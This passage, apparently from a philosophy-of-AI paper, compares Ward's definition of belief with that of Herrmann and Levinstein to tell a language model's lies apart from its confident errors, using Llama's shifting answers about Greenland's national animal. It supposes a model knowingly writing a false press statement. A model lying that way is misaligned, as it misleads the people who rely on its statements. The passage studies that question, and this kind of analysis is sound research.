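Ward's definition classifies lies more easily than confident errors. Under this definition, a model does not believe a false press statement if it would write the same statement after reading the true figure. Llama, however, acts as though Greenland's national animal is the polar bear after one prompt and the Arctic fox after another, and would presumably change either answer if told it was wrong. Ward's definition therefore gives Llama a different belief after each prompt, while Herrmann and Levinstein would take the inconsistency as a reason to doubt that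 it has any belief on the matter.
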